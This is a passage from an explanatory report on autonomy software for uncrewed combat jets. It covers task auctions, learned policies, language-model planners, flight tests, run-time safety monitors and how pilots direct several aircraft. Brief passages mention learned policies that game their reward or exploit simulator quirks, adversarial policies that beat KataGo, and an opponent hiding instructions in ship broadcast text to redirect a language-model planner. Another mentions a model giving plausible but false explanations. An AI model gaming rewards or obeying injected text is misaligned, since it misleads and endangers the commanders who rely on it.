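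This assumes that the time an aircraft needs for an area doesn't depend on what it did before. In practice it often does. If searching area 2 leaves B far from area 3, B might need 14 minutes for area 3 instead of 6, and A should win that area if it can still search it in 12. Many auctions therefore assign one task at a time, and the aircraft recalculate their bids after each one.

Now suppose B drops out before starting. A needs 25 minutes to search all three areas alone, so the search ends 14 minutes later than planned. If A has only 15 minutes left, it can search areas 1 and 2 in 13 minutes and leave area 3, or search area 3 in 12 minutes and leave the other two. Areas 1 and 3 together would take 16 minutes, one more than A has.

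Another auction can't settle this, because A is the only bidder. If A takes the tasks that use the least fuel first, it will search areas 1 and 2 and skip area 3, whatever is there. If area 3 covers the approach to a port, the commander must have told the software beforehand that area 3 is worth more than the other two combined. Or the commander could let A use one minute of its reserve fuel to search areas 1 and 3.

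An inspector can check the bidding rule and rerun the auction on paper for every combination of lost aircraft. Bad bids and missing messages cause most failures. An aircraft that underestimates its fuel use will win too many tasks and leave some unfinished. If messages get lost during the auction, both aircraft may search the same area, or each may leave it to the other. When B goes silent, A can't immediately tell whether B has crashed or is still searching area 2.

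### Policies learned by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, software flies a simulated aircraft and receives a reward for good outcomes, such as getting behind an opponent. Training adjusts the numbers in a neural network so that actions that led to rewards become more likely. After very many simulated fights, the engineers freeze the network. In flight, it takes in data on the current situation many times a second and outputs an action, such as a rate of turn. It has no separate trigger for changing its plan. Any change in the inputs can change the action, and sometimes a small change in the inputs produces a big change in the action.

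A learned policy has no table or list of priorities to read, so the inspector has to rely on the reward, the range of conditions in the simulator, and the results of tests on the frozen version. Mathematical proof is sometimes possible for small networks. *Reluplex* (Katz et al., 2017) proved that networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft had certain safety properties over whole ranges of inputs, but each network had only 300 artificial neurons. For larger policies, inspectors depend mainly on testing, which is most informative about conditions like those tested.

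A policy may earn its reward in a way its designers never intended, or exploit a quirk of the simulator that doesn't exist in real flight. An opponent can also search for the policy's weaknesses. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, a Go program that normally plays better than any human, even though human amateurs could easily beat the new program. Strong average performance, even against experts, is therefore weak evidence that a learned policy will cope with an enemy who has studied it.

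### Language models as planners

A language model could turn an order in ordinary words into tasks. In a cautious design, other software describes the situation and the permitted tasks in text, and the model proposes a sequence of tasks. A separate program rejects any task that isn't permitted or that breaks a limit, and a conventional planner works out the routes. A new order, or a report that contradicts the current plan, would trigger a new proposal. Each proposal may take seconds, so the method suits decisions such as which area to search next, but not steering through a tight turn.

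The inspector can check the task list and the rejecting program thoroughly, but can only sample the model's proposals. The sample should include the same order in several wordings, because the wording can change the plan. A model can also misread an ambiguous order or build a plan around something that isn't in the picture. The task list offers little protection if every task is permitted but the combination is foolish, such as sending both jets north. If the text includes anything from outside the team, such as the name a ship broadcasts, an opponent can try to hide an instruction in it.

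Public accounts of the CCA flights don't describe a language model doing the planning. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*, Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force unit that develops tactics for these aircraft, would like to ask a language model after a sortie why the aircraft acted as it did. The capability is still in development. How far anyone could trust the answers would depend on the planning method. An optimiser can record the scores of the plans it rejected, so a language model could report the actual reason for a turn. A learned policy keeps no such record, so the language model might give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the turn.

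### Simulated dogfights and the first flights

The early milestones came from reinforcement learning. In August 2020, the US defence research agency DARPA held the final of AlphaDogfight, a contest between eight teams' programs in a simulated F-16. The winner, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot by five fights to nil. But the fights allowed only guns, and the program always had its opponent's exact position, so it faced none of the sensor problems that A and B have. A policy can also learn any tactic that its reward and simulator allow, and this one did well with head-on gun attacks at close range, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision. Shield AI, one of the firms now supplying software for the CCAs, bought Heron in 2021.

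DARPA and the Air Force then put learned policies into the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. The policies first flew the aircraft in December 2022. In September 2023 it fought mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other at up to 1,200 miles per hour. DARPA reported in April 2024 that the safety pilots on board had not needed to take over during the dogfights, but it didn't disclose who won. It also reported more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights, which suggests how much work it takes to move from a simulator to a real aircraft.

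In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, on a Gripen E fighter. In three flights, Centaur manoeuvred the aircraft in mock combat beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire. The opponent on the third flight was a real Gripen D. A safety pilot was on board throughout. Long-range combat is closer to what a CCA would do than a gun fight is, because the outcome depends heavily on sensors and the timing of a shot. Both companies called the flights a success but published no tally of wins and losses.

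NAVAIR's *Navy demonstrates AI-enabled autonomy for future collaborative combat aircraft* describes a December 2025 US Navy test in which Hivemind, Shield AI's mission software, flew two real target drones in a team with a virtual F/A-18. The F/A-18 directed the drones to defend patrol areas, and they responded when two simulated enemy aircraft tried to enter. Simulated enemies make a test cheap, safe and easy to repeat, but they also meant the drones didn't have to find a real aircraft with their own sensors. The Navy gave no measure of how well the drones defended the areas.

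### Mission software that can change aircraft

The CCA programme uses a common architecture called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). The government owns A-GRA, which standardizes the connection between mission autonomy and the flight autonomy that comes with each aircraft. For take-off, a human operator gives the basic direction, the mission software passes an instruction across the connection, and the flight software gets the aircraft into the air.

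In February 2026, two pairs of companies tested the arrangement in flight on the CCAs. Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software flew first, on General Atomics' YFQ-42A. General Atomics reported that the aircraft accurately carried out commands from an operator at a ground station for more than four hours. Aviation News' *Collins Aerospace Successfully Tests Sidekick Autonomy Software on YFQ-42A Jet* calls the tasks complex and combat-relevant but doesn't specify them. The Aviationist's *U.S. Air Force Integrates Open-Architecture for Mission Autonomy on CCAs* (2026) points out that Collins described the integration as rapid without giving a timeframe.

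Later that month, Hivemind flew on Anduril's YFQ-44A. Shield AI's *Hivemind successfully completes first CCA flight test aboard Anduril’s YFQ-44A aircraft* (2026) reports that Hivemind completed every test point, including mid-flight changes to the mission, but gives no detailed results. The aircraft then switched to Lattice, Anduril's own mission software, without landing. According to Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness*, Lattice ran the same test cards as Hivemind. The companies haven't published a comparison of the two.

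The main benefit for competition is that the Air Force can replace the software without replacing the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* presents this as protection against "vendor lock", in which a buyer can't leave its supplier. Slides from AFLCMC, the Air Force centre that manages such programmes, also mention reusing software on other platforms to avoid paying twice. Companies can also join late. The Air Force never confirmed Anduril as one of the five firms with early autonomy contracts, and Anduril seems to have funded the development of Lattice itself. But Anduril also built the aircraft that Lattice flew on, so an outsider might find it harder to join late.

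The evidence that any product will run on any aircraft is still incomplete. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Sidekick and Hivemind had each flown aircraft from both manufacturers. In the same article, however, Shield AI's Ben Bradley says that the Air Force paired Hivemind with Anduril for flight tests, and that Hivemind flew General Atomics' CCA in simulation. Hivemind had also flown the MQ-20, General Atomics' older jet. The February flights therefore tested two of the four possible pairings of the two products with the two CCAs. Bradley says fitting Hivemind to a new aircraft takes a matter of weeks.

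A common connection also makes the software easier to check. When two products fly the same test cards on the same aircraft in one sortie, the weather is similar too, so a difference in the results probably comes from the software. Because the flight software stays the same, a company can update its mission software without repeating every flight-safety check.

However, two parts that each pass their tests can still work badly together. If the mission software is built for tighter turns than the aircraft can make with a full load, it will plan badly even though its instructions are in the correct format. Testers therefore have to check each combination. Three mission products on two aircraft make six combinations, and updating each product four times a year would require 24 checks a year. Pilots have to adjust too. Jensen noted that the products are neither the same nor completely equal,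 so a pilot who has learned what to expect from Sidekick may misjudge Hivemind.

### From one aircraft to several

Anduril expected the new software to allow flights with several aircraft. In The Aviationist's *YFQ-44A CCA Tests Shield AI’s Hivemind and Anduril’s Lattice AIs* (2026), Anduril's Jason Levin lists these flights among the next steps, along with weapons and crewed fighters. Shield AI (2026) announced that its production contract of June 2026 also focuses on several aircraft working together under human supervision. In August, Shield AI reported that three Mighty Hornet III drones had made a coordinated search of a wide area in Taiwan. Engineers at the Taiwanese institute that makes the drones had developed and installed the software in less than three months, with Shield AI's help.

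CCAs first flew in formation on 26 October, a few weeks after the F-22 pilot had directed a single YFQ-44A, and the flight was announced on 9 November. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026) reports that two FQ-44As flew together over the Nevada Test and Training Range and carried out coordinated air-combat manoeuvres with Hivemind. According to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026), these were tactics for fighting other aircraft beyond visual range.

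Comoglio (2026), in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*, attributes the claim to Shield AI, which has an obvious interest in it. The Greek article's AI-generated summary adds that an operator on the ground gave the two aircraft general instructions. If that is right, the flight tested how the uncrewed aircraft worked with each other, while the October flight with the F-22 tested how one of them worked with a pilot in the air. No score, count of failed attempts, or description of the planning method that divided the work between the two jets appears to be public. The formation flight is good evidence that Hivemind can coordinate two real CCAs, but much weaker evidence that their tactics would beat a capable opponent.

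A bigger trial, an exercise called Emerald Flag, was about to start in early December 2026. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew roughly 1,785 miles from Nevada to Florida to take part. *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise* (Trevithick and Altman, 2026) reports that it is their first large exercise with crewed fighters. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the Air Force's experimental unit had said in September that they would learn about trust, and about basics such as whether the radio and the button for marking a target work properly.

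### Updates between flights and learning in flight

The Air Force wants to change the software often. Jensen wants to fly, criticise the result, send fixes to the company and have an improved version the next day, according to Autonomy Global's *An Inside Look at the Air Force’s Robot Wingmen*. Shield AI's Todd Wesley said in November that his company and the aircraft's developers were getting close to overnight updates, Lenta.ru's *Ведомые БПЛА ВВС США выполнили совместные маневры воздушного боя* (2026) reports, citing Defense News.

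How much an inspector can check in one night depends on the planning method. In a state machine or behaviour tree, the inspector can see which states or branches have changed and concentrate on them. A change to one number in an optimiser's scoring rule is just as easy to see, but it may alter plans in situations unrelated to the original complaint. Retraining a learned policy can change every number in the network, so testers can't assume that any earlier behaviour is unchanged. They can replay a large library of recorded and simulated situations overnight and compare the old and new versions, but this covers only the situations in the library.

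As of early December 2026, no armed force had publicly confirmed that a fielded platform keeps learning in use. Much of this work is secret, so some may exist. A buyer can check its own aircraft by comparing the digital fingerprints of the files that hold the decision rules before take-off and after landing. If the fingerprints match and the software can't store changed rules anywhere else, no new rules from the flight remain on the aircraft. The buyer also needs to check the rules while the software is running to rule out temporary changes that disappear when the computer shuts down.

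## Setting limits that the machine may not cross

Testers can't check every plan that new mission software might produce, least of all overnight. Engineers can still guard against the worst results with run-time assurance. They place a simpler, checked system between the software and the aircraft's controls, where it monitors the software during flight and takes over before the aircraft crosses a set limit. In the patrol, one limit is the eastern edge of the block, and the system has to keep A and B west of it whatever their planners choose.

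### How the layer takes over

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe a design with a main controller, a monitor, a backup controller and a rule for switching between the two controllers. The main controller can be a planner, a learned policy or a human pilot, and nobody has to prove that it is safe. In a common version, the software repeats these steps many times a second:

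1. The main controller issues a command, such as "continue east".
2. The monitor predicts where that command would put the aircraft a moment later, then simulates the backup manoeuvre from there.
3. If the backup would still keep the aircraft inside every limit, the command goes through unchanged.
4. If it wouldn't, the software blocks the command and starts the backup at once, while it still works.
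5. When the hand-back condition is met, the main controller gets control again.

The monitor simulates the backup because an aircraft can be within a limit but already certain to cross it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit the wall but can't brake in time to avoid it.

The backup must also end somewhere safe. A jet can't stop the way a car can, so B's backup might be to turn away from the line and then circle at a fixed height, which is safe only while the fuel lasts.

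The simplest hand-back rule returns control to B's planner as soon as the danger has passed. But if the planner's route still leads east, B will approach the line, turn away and approach again, wasting fuel each time. A stricter rule could keep the backup in control until B is 5 km clear and the planner has a new route that stays west. It could also require a person's approval, though B can't get that while the link is down.

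### Simplex and safety filters

The oldest form of this design is Simplex, which switches completely from the main controller to the backup. Its developer, the computer scientist Lui Sha, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates it with two programs that sort a list. Engineers have proved the slow one correct but can't prove the fast one. They give the fast program a time limit to rearrange the list, then check the result. If the result is late or wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead. The combination always sorts correctly, and checking that a list is sorted is much easier than proving that a complicated program will always sort it.

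Sha uses the Boeing 777 as an example from aviation. Its normal flight software is complex, and its second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The 777 should therefore stay within the conditions that the older control laws can handle.

A Simplex layer works only if faults in the main software can't corrupt or delay it. B loses both its mission software and its backup if they share a computer and the mission software freezes it.

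The layer suits the overnight updates that the Air Force wants. It doesn't rely on assumptions about the main controller, so engineers don't have to verify the layer again each time the mission software changes. The verification covers only the limits that the layer enforces, so an update could still make B search badly without crossing the line.

Engineers usually prove in advance that the backup controller is safe. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace this proof. If a new backup plan fails the check, the aircraft can follow the last one that passed. Designers can then use a more capable backup controller, even a neural network, but the monitor has to do more computation in flight.

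A safety filter changes a command only as much as necessary, which avoids the jolt of a full switch. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, describe a filter that blends the requested command with the backup:

$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_{\text{requested}}+\lambda\,u_{\text{backup}}$$

Far from any limit, $\lambda$ is 0 and the planner's request goes through. At the limit, $\lambda$ is 1 and the backup has full control. If the planner requests straight flight and the backup is a turn of 8 degrees per second, a $\lambda$ of 0.25 gives a turn of 2 degrees per second.

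Singletary and colleagues tested the filter on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that had earlier flown under the control of learned policies. Over five flights and 14 scenarios, it enforced limits on g-forces, minimum and maximum altitudes, and a geographic boundary. It held every limit, even when pilots tried to break them. Fourteen scenarios is a small sample, but these attempts were a tougher test than routine flying. However, a human was the main controller in these flights. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a similar layer supervising a neural network, but only in a simulation of the same aircraft.

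### Where the jet has to turn

Suppose B is flying straight at the eastern line at 200 m/s, and its backup is a level 3 g turn. In such a turn, the wings produce lift equal to three times the aircraft's weight. Some of that lift holds the aircraft up, which leaves about 2.83 g to turn it. The radius is

$$r=\frac{v^2}{g\sqrt{n^2-1}}=\frac{200^2}{9.81\times\sqrt{3^2-1}}\approx 1{,}440\text{ m}$$

where $v$ is the speed and $n$ is 3. B has to turn through 90 degrees before it is flying parallel to the line, and by then it is one radius closer. A one-second delay, for the calculation and for rolling into the turn, adds 200 m. The monitor must therefore act at least 1.64 km before the line.

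It also needs a margin for position error. If B's position has a standard error of 200 m, a margin of three standard errors adds 600 m, for a total of 2.24 km. A 20 m/s wind blowing towards the line would carry B about 250 m further during the 12 seconds of delay and turning.

The distance depends heavily on speed and direction, as these figures without margins show.

| Approach | Turn | Delay | Total |
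|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m/s, straight at the line | 1.44 km | 0.20 km | 1.64 km |
| 300 m/s, straight at the line | 3.24 km | 0.30 km | 3.54 km |
| 200 m/s, at 30 degrees to the line | 0.19 km | 0.10 km | 0.29 km |

A fixed strip 1.64 km wide would be too narrow for the faster jet and wider than necessary for the jet approaching at an angle. A monitor that simulates the turn from the current speed and heading avoids both problems, but it needs a good model of the aircraft.

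The turn must not break another limit, such as the minimum distance from A. Engineers can give each limit its own monitor and backup, which makes the parts easier to check. But one experimental system of this type deals with the most critical danger first, so if B is about to hit the ground and cross the line, it might avoid the ground but still cross the line. Commanders should know which limit gives way in such a conflict. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits, though Hobbs and colleagues warn that it costs much more and takes longer to develop.

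### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used a form of run-time assurance, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), on F-16s since 2014. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn of nearly 9 g. The jet dived from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

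Auto GCAS is a Simplex design with the pilot as the main controller. It continually predicts the path a recovery would take and compares it with a stored terrain map, plus a buffer. On the F-16, the recovery is always a roll to wings level and a 5 g pull. Engineers can test a single fixed manoeuvre thoroughly, and pilots recognise it from their training. The system returns control as soon as the aircraft will clear the ground.

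The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The number depends on what counts as a save. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reports that the Air Force Safety Center counts three saves on the F-22, while Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts one. In one disputed case, the system only sounded an alert and the pilot pulled up. The F-22 version uses a minimum altitude chosen by the pilot instead of a terrain map, and Lockheed lacked the data for its usual analysis.

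The 2016 case is much clearer, because an unconscious pilot could not have pulled up. AFRL states that flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 fatalities and that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. A list of saves can't confirm the 98% figure without a count of the crashes that the system failed to prevent. The record is still strong evidence that a simple backup can work in service. But the ground is fixed and mapped, which makes it an easier limit to enforce than distance from another aircraft.

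### The YFQ-42A crash

The YFQ-42A whose autopilot miscalculated its weight and centre of gravity crashed on 6 April 2026, shortly after taking off from General Atomics' airport. Nobody was hurt, but the aircraft was a total loss. A spokesman said that day in General Atomics' *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) that "established procedures and safeguards worked as intended". Those safeguards protected people on the ground, but nothing on board prevented the crash.

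In Trimble (2026), *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*, David Alexander, the company's president, compares the YFQ-42's new autopilot with the standard one on General Atomics' long-endurance drones. The standard autopilot had flown close to 700,000 sorties and 9.3 million hours, but on drones that don't manoeuvre hard. The new one had to handle high-g snap turns without overstressing the aircraft, and it had made only about 43 flights by the time Alexander spoke, after the crash. The older autopilot's record is very little evidence of how reliable the new one is, and a few dozen flights are too few to show that a fault is rare.

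The new autopilot had several layers of protection that limited the commands and adjusted those limits for speed. It used a model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements needed for a desired motion. If such a model has the wrong weight or balance, the control movements can be wrong, and so can any limits the software calculates from it. The public accounts don't explain how the error brought the aircraft down, or whether the protections contributed.

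Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026) reports that flights resumed on 20 May after technical authorities approved the corrected software. Ground tests had continued during the pause, and the Air Force had flown an exercise with the rival YFQ-44A in the week of the crash. Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who oversees the programme, said that the response supported the policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the aircraft has since fired an AIM-120 missile from its internal weapons bay at a digital target.

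The boundary case shows how a wrong weight can defeat a protective layer. Suppose B weighs 25% more than its software assumes. The lift that would produce a 3 g turn at the assumed weight then produces only 2.4 g, and the turn radius grows from 1.44 km to 1.87 km. Including the one-second delay, B needs 2.07 km to turn before the line. A monitor that acts at 1.64 km would let B cross the line by about 430 m, even though its software has no programming error.

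An independent measurement could expose the mistake. If B's accelerometers show 2.4 g when the model predicts 3 g, the software should stop relying on the model. Auto GCAS has checks of this kind, partly so that a failed navigation system can't make it roll the jet upside down and pull into the ground. Auto GCAS doesn't activate if a system it depends on has failed. That is sensible with a pilot on board, but on B it would leave the untrusted planner in sole control. An uncrewed jet therefore needs a different response to a doubtful input, such as wider margins and an early return.

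### Limits that software can and can't enforce

Hobbs and colleagues write each limit as a quantity that must never fall below zero. If two aircraft must stay at least 30 m apart, that quantity is the distance between them minus 30 m. Limits on altitude, area, speed, g-force and fuel can all be written this way. Sensors can measure these values, a model can predict them, and engineers can usually find a manoeuvre that keeps them within bounds.

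Limits on a whole mission are harder to write. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that earlier work mostly prevents collisions and unsafe manoeuvres, without checking whether a high-level command leaves the mission achievable. B could turn north within every flight limit and still use the fuel it needs to search the south. A monitor could check for this, but only if someone has specified which parts of the mission matter.

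"Never fire at a civilian" is hard to enforce this way because no sensor measures whether a person is a civilian. That depends on the person's role and conduct, and on the law. The backup is simple, since the software only has to block the shot, but knowing when to block it is difficult. Designers could require a 99% probability that the target is hostile, but the monitor would then be checking an estimate. In the earlier example of double counting, three copies of one flag raised the displayed probability to 99.8% when the correct figure was 67%, so this rule would have allowed the shot.

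Software can enforce narrower rules, such as keeping weapons locked outside a stated area or until the pilot sends an authenticated approval. These rules can reduce the danger to civilians, but a person still has to judge who is a civilian.

### The cost of caution and the power to change a limit

Wide margins can make an aircraft useless. In a corridor 5 km wide, a margin of 2.24 km on each side leaves B about 500 m to fly in. Needless takeovers also make people distrust the system. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably switch Auto GCAS off after a single false pull-up, and would then lose all of its protection.

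The developers of Auto GCAS therefore ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. Based on the results, the developers decided that an automatic recovery should begin less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. An attentive pilot would have pulled up by then, so the system rarely interferes.

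A buyer of uncrewed jets can measure the same trade-off by recording how often the layer takes over, for how long, and how much safety margin remained each time. The layer also adds cost, parts that can fail and another target for hackers. Hobbs and colleagues advise against adding the layer if a simple controller can do the whole job and engineers can test it fully.

F-16 pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying. They are on board and bear the risk themselves. The pilot directing B is elsewhere, and the risk may fall on people below B, so the authority to change its limits should be assigned more carefully. A reasonable arrangement would let only engineers change structural limits, after testing, and let the commander set areas and altitudes before take-off. The pilot could tighten a limit at any time but loosen it only within a range the commander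 had approved. The mission software should not be able to change any limit.

People can also enter a limit incorrectly. If someone types in the eastern line 5 km too far east, the layer will hold B to the wrong line. A second person should compare the loaded limits with the written order before take-off, and the aircraft should record every later change and who made it.

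## Dividing the work and giving orders

Somebody still has to tell A and B what to do within the limits that a protective layer enforces. A person can steer an uncrewed aircraft, give it waypoints, call a named play, or state a goal with limits. Each method leaves more to the software than the one before, and the choice strongly affects how many aircraft one person can direct.

### From steering to stating an aim

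Suppose the pilot in the fighter wants B to look at the contact. The pilot can steer B by watching its camera picture and moving a stick. Flight autonomy keeps B stable, and mission autonomy does nothing. Steering takes the pilot's full attention and a fast link. If the picture takes half a second to arrive and the correction takes another half second to get back, B travels 200 m before it responds when flying at 200 m/s. Steering suits an operator with no other job, such as the people who drive most of Ukraine's uncrewed ground vehicles. The pilot of a single-seat fighter can't steer a second aircraft while flying their own.

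With waypoints, the pilot marks points on a map, and B flies from one to the next. The pilot can do other work while B flies, but the points don't move. A contact flying at 250 m/s covers 30 km in two minutes, so B may arrive after the contact has left unless the pilot keeps moving the points. The pilot also has to work out whether the route leaves enough fuel and brings the camera within range.

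A play is a named task, such as "investigate", that designers have prepared with a few blanks to fill in. The pilot picks the play, the contact and perhaps the sensor. B's software works out the route and adjusts it as the contact moves. The pilot has to know exactly what each play makes the aircraft do, including when the play ends. If "investigate" means circling the contact until somebody cancels the play, a pilot who expects B to resume its search will leave the southern half of the block uncovered. When no play fits the situation, the pilot has to go back to setting waypoints.

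*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes a swarm of small drones and ground robots with plays for watching a building, cordoning off an area and exploring indoors. The commander can name the vehicles for a play, name a group, or let the software pick nearby vehicles with the right equipment. Naming each vehicle gives the most control but takes the longest. When a drone's battery runs low, another can take over its task without a new order.

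The patrol order stated an aim with limits. It included identifying whatever the jets found, so the pilot doesn't have to ask B to look at the contact. Much of the work moves to before the mission, when the pilot has to decide what matters most and when the jets should ask for input. The software uses its defaults, such as the points B gives to searching and identifying, for anything the pilot leaves out.

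| Method | What the pilot does | What the software does | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering | Controls every turn | Keeps the aircraft stable | The link is slow, or the pilot looks away |
| Waypoints | Draws and updates the route | Flies the route | The situation changes and the route doesn't |
| Named play | Picks a task and fills in the details | Plans the route and adjusts it | The pilot misremembers the play, or none fits |
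| Aim with limits | Sets priorities, limits and reasons to call | Chooses the tasks and their order | The order omits something important |

### Moving authority during a mission

A pilot can use several of these methods in one flight, for example by letting B search freely and then giving it waypoints near the eastern line. Each change moves authority between the pilot and B, and both need the same information about who has it. If the pilot thinks B is choosing its own route while B is waiting for a waypoint, nobody is directing B. One safeguard is to require an explicit offer and acceptance for each change, and to keep the old arrangement in force until the acceptance arrives.

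Handing control back also takes time, because the pilot has to understand the situation before acting. In the earlier calculation, B had to begin its turn 2.24 km from the line, or 11 seconds away at 200 m/s. A pilot busy with something else could easily spend those 11 seconds finding B on the display. Planned handovers should therefore happen well before a limit, with the automatic backup in reserve.

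The order can state in advance which changes B may make without asking. For example, B might change its route freely if it loses less than five minutes of search time, and ask the pilot about any change that would lose more. The pilot then has fewer questions to answer, but B also needs a rule for what to do when the pilot doesn't reply.

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, propose adjusting the machine's authority continuously. Their computer model raises authority with trust and shared awareness, and lowers it with uncertainty. In their example, it changes at the rate

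$$\dot U=0.45\,T+0.35\,S-0.25\,\sigma$$

where $T$ is the person's trust in the machine, $S$ is how closely the two agree about the situation, and $\sigma$ is the uncertainty of the environment. The example starts with a trust of 0.40, a shared awareness of 0.25 and an uncertainty of 0.35. The rate is therefore 0.18, and the machine gains authority. At those levels of trust and awareness, uncertainty would have to triple, to more than 1.07, before authority began to fall.

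In the simulation, the machine gained authority gradually for the first half hour, then abruptly lost it when trust collapsed. No people took part, and Maathuis and Cools chose the numbers, so the result doesn't predict how a real team would behave. The workload equation also needs checking before anyone reuses it. As printed, it makes the person's workload grow faster when the machine has more authority, although the accompanying text describes delegation as relieving the person.

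Still, if B abruptly lost its authority in the air, the pilot would have to direct both jets in detail, probably at the most confusing moment of the mission. Designers can instead return functions to the pilot one at a time. B might first need approval for new tasks while it continues to choose its own routes. Trust is also a risky basis for giving a machine more authority, because people can trust a machine too much.

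### How many aircraft one pilot can direct

Fan-out is the number of uncrewed vehicles one person can direct at once. A common estimate uses neglect time, which is how long a vehicle can work usefully without a new order, and interaction time, which is how long the person takes to give it one.

$$\text{fan-out}=\frac{\text{neglect time}}{\text{interaction time}}+1$$

Suppose a play takes 30 seconds to call and keeps a jet usefully busy for 120 seconds. After giving one jet its order, the pilot has time to give orders to four more before the first needs another, so the fan-out is five.

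Jets also wait for attention. The pilot may take a while to notice that a jet has finished, and then has to recall what it was doing. If this adds 30 seconds to each order, every jet takes up 60 seconds instead of 30:

$$\frac{120}{30+30}+1=3$$

Waiting half a minute per order reduces the team by two jets, so a clear alert or a display that summarises what the jet has just done could help more than a faster menu.

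How a pilot gives orders affects both how long a jet can be left alone (its neglect time) and how long the pilot spends instructing it. A jet that needs constant steering has a neglect time of zero, so the pilot can control only one (a fan-out of one). If a jet can fly for 60 seconds before the pilot has to spend 30 seconds redrawing its route, the fan-out is three, before counting any waiting time. Broader orders raise the fan-out because they keep a jet busy for longer, provided its work remains useful.

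The formula gives an upper limit. With five jets and no waiting, the pilot spends all 150 seconds of every cycle giving orders and has no time to fly the fighter. *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Cummings and Guerlain, 2007) suggests a more realistic limit. In this simulator study, 42 US Navy personnel supervised 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles in flight while doing other tasks. Their performance and situational awareness dropped significantly at 16 missiles, and the results suggested that people start to do worse when they are busy more than about 70% of the time.

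Seventy per cent of a 150-second cycle is 105 seconds, enough for three jets at 30 seconds each. Those sailors sat at screens and had no aircraft of their own to fly. If a fighter pilot can spare only 40% of the time for the drones, the pilot can handle two, and waiting could reduce that number further.

Requests also tend to arrive together, which averages don't show. A new contact can make every jet need an order at once. If five jets ask at the same moment and each request takes 30 seconds to handle, the last jet waits two minutes for its turn and flies 24 km in that time at 200 m/s. The formula also treats a question about a route and a request to fire as equal if they take the same time, though a mistake about firing could kill someone.

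Vehicles can also block one another from completing their tasks. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown, 2023) describes this problem in a swarm whose goal was to launch 250 vehicles from a small area. Even a person with unlimited attention would have had to deal with the congestion. But a person who gives one order to a group of twenty vehicles can direct far more vehicles than the formula predicts, because each group then counts as one unit.

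### One commander and a hundred robots

The best-known evidence about groups comes from OFFSET, a DARPA programme to develop swarms for operations in towns. Adams and colleagues studied one OFFSET team's final field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Small drones and ground robots, costing about $750 to $3,900 each, searched a mock town for coded tags that stood for things such as civilians, enemies and explosives. Some tags could disable a robot until a "medic" revived it.

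One commander directed the swarm from a room with no view of it, wearing a virtual-reality headset that displayed a model of the town. Before each mission, the team wrote a plan with several phases. The commander started each phase when conditions were right and called extra plays as information came in. The display grouped vehicles that shared a play, and one image in the paper shows six groups setting off on a mission. According to Oregon State University, Adams compared the commander to an American football quarterback who selects a play and makes minor adjustments.

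On the main days of the study, the swarm had 81 to 93 real vehicles and 30 to 125 virtual ones. The interface handled both kinds the same way, so the virtual vehicles also needed the commander's attention, but they couldn't hit physical obstacles such as power lines. The largest deployment had 140 real and 60 virtual vehicles. Two commanders ran it together, and the researchers recorded no workload data for it.

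Adams and colleagues estimated workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. They classed a score of 60 or more out of 100 as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% reached that level, or about 32 minutes out of 17 hours. They also write that the commanders crossed the threshold frequently, so most of the overloads seem to have been short. The commanders completed their missions, and the researchers answer yes to the question in their paper's title.

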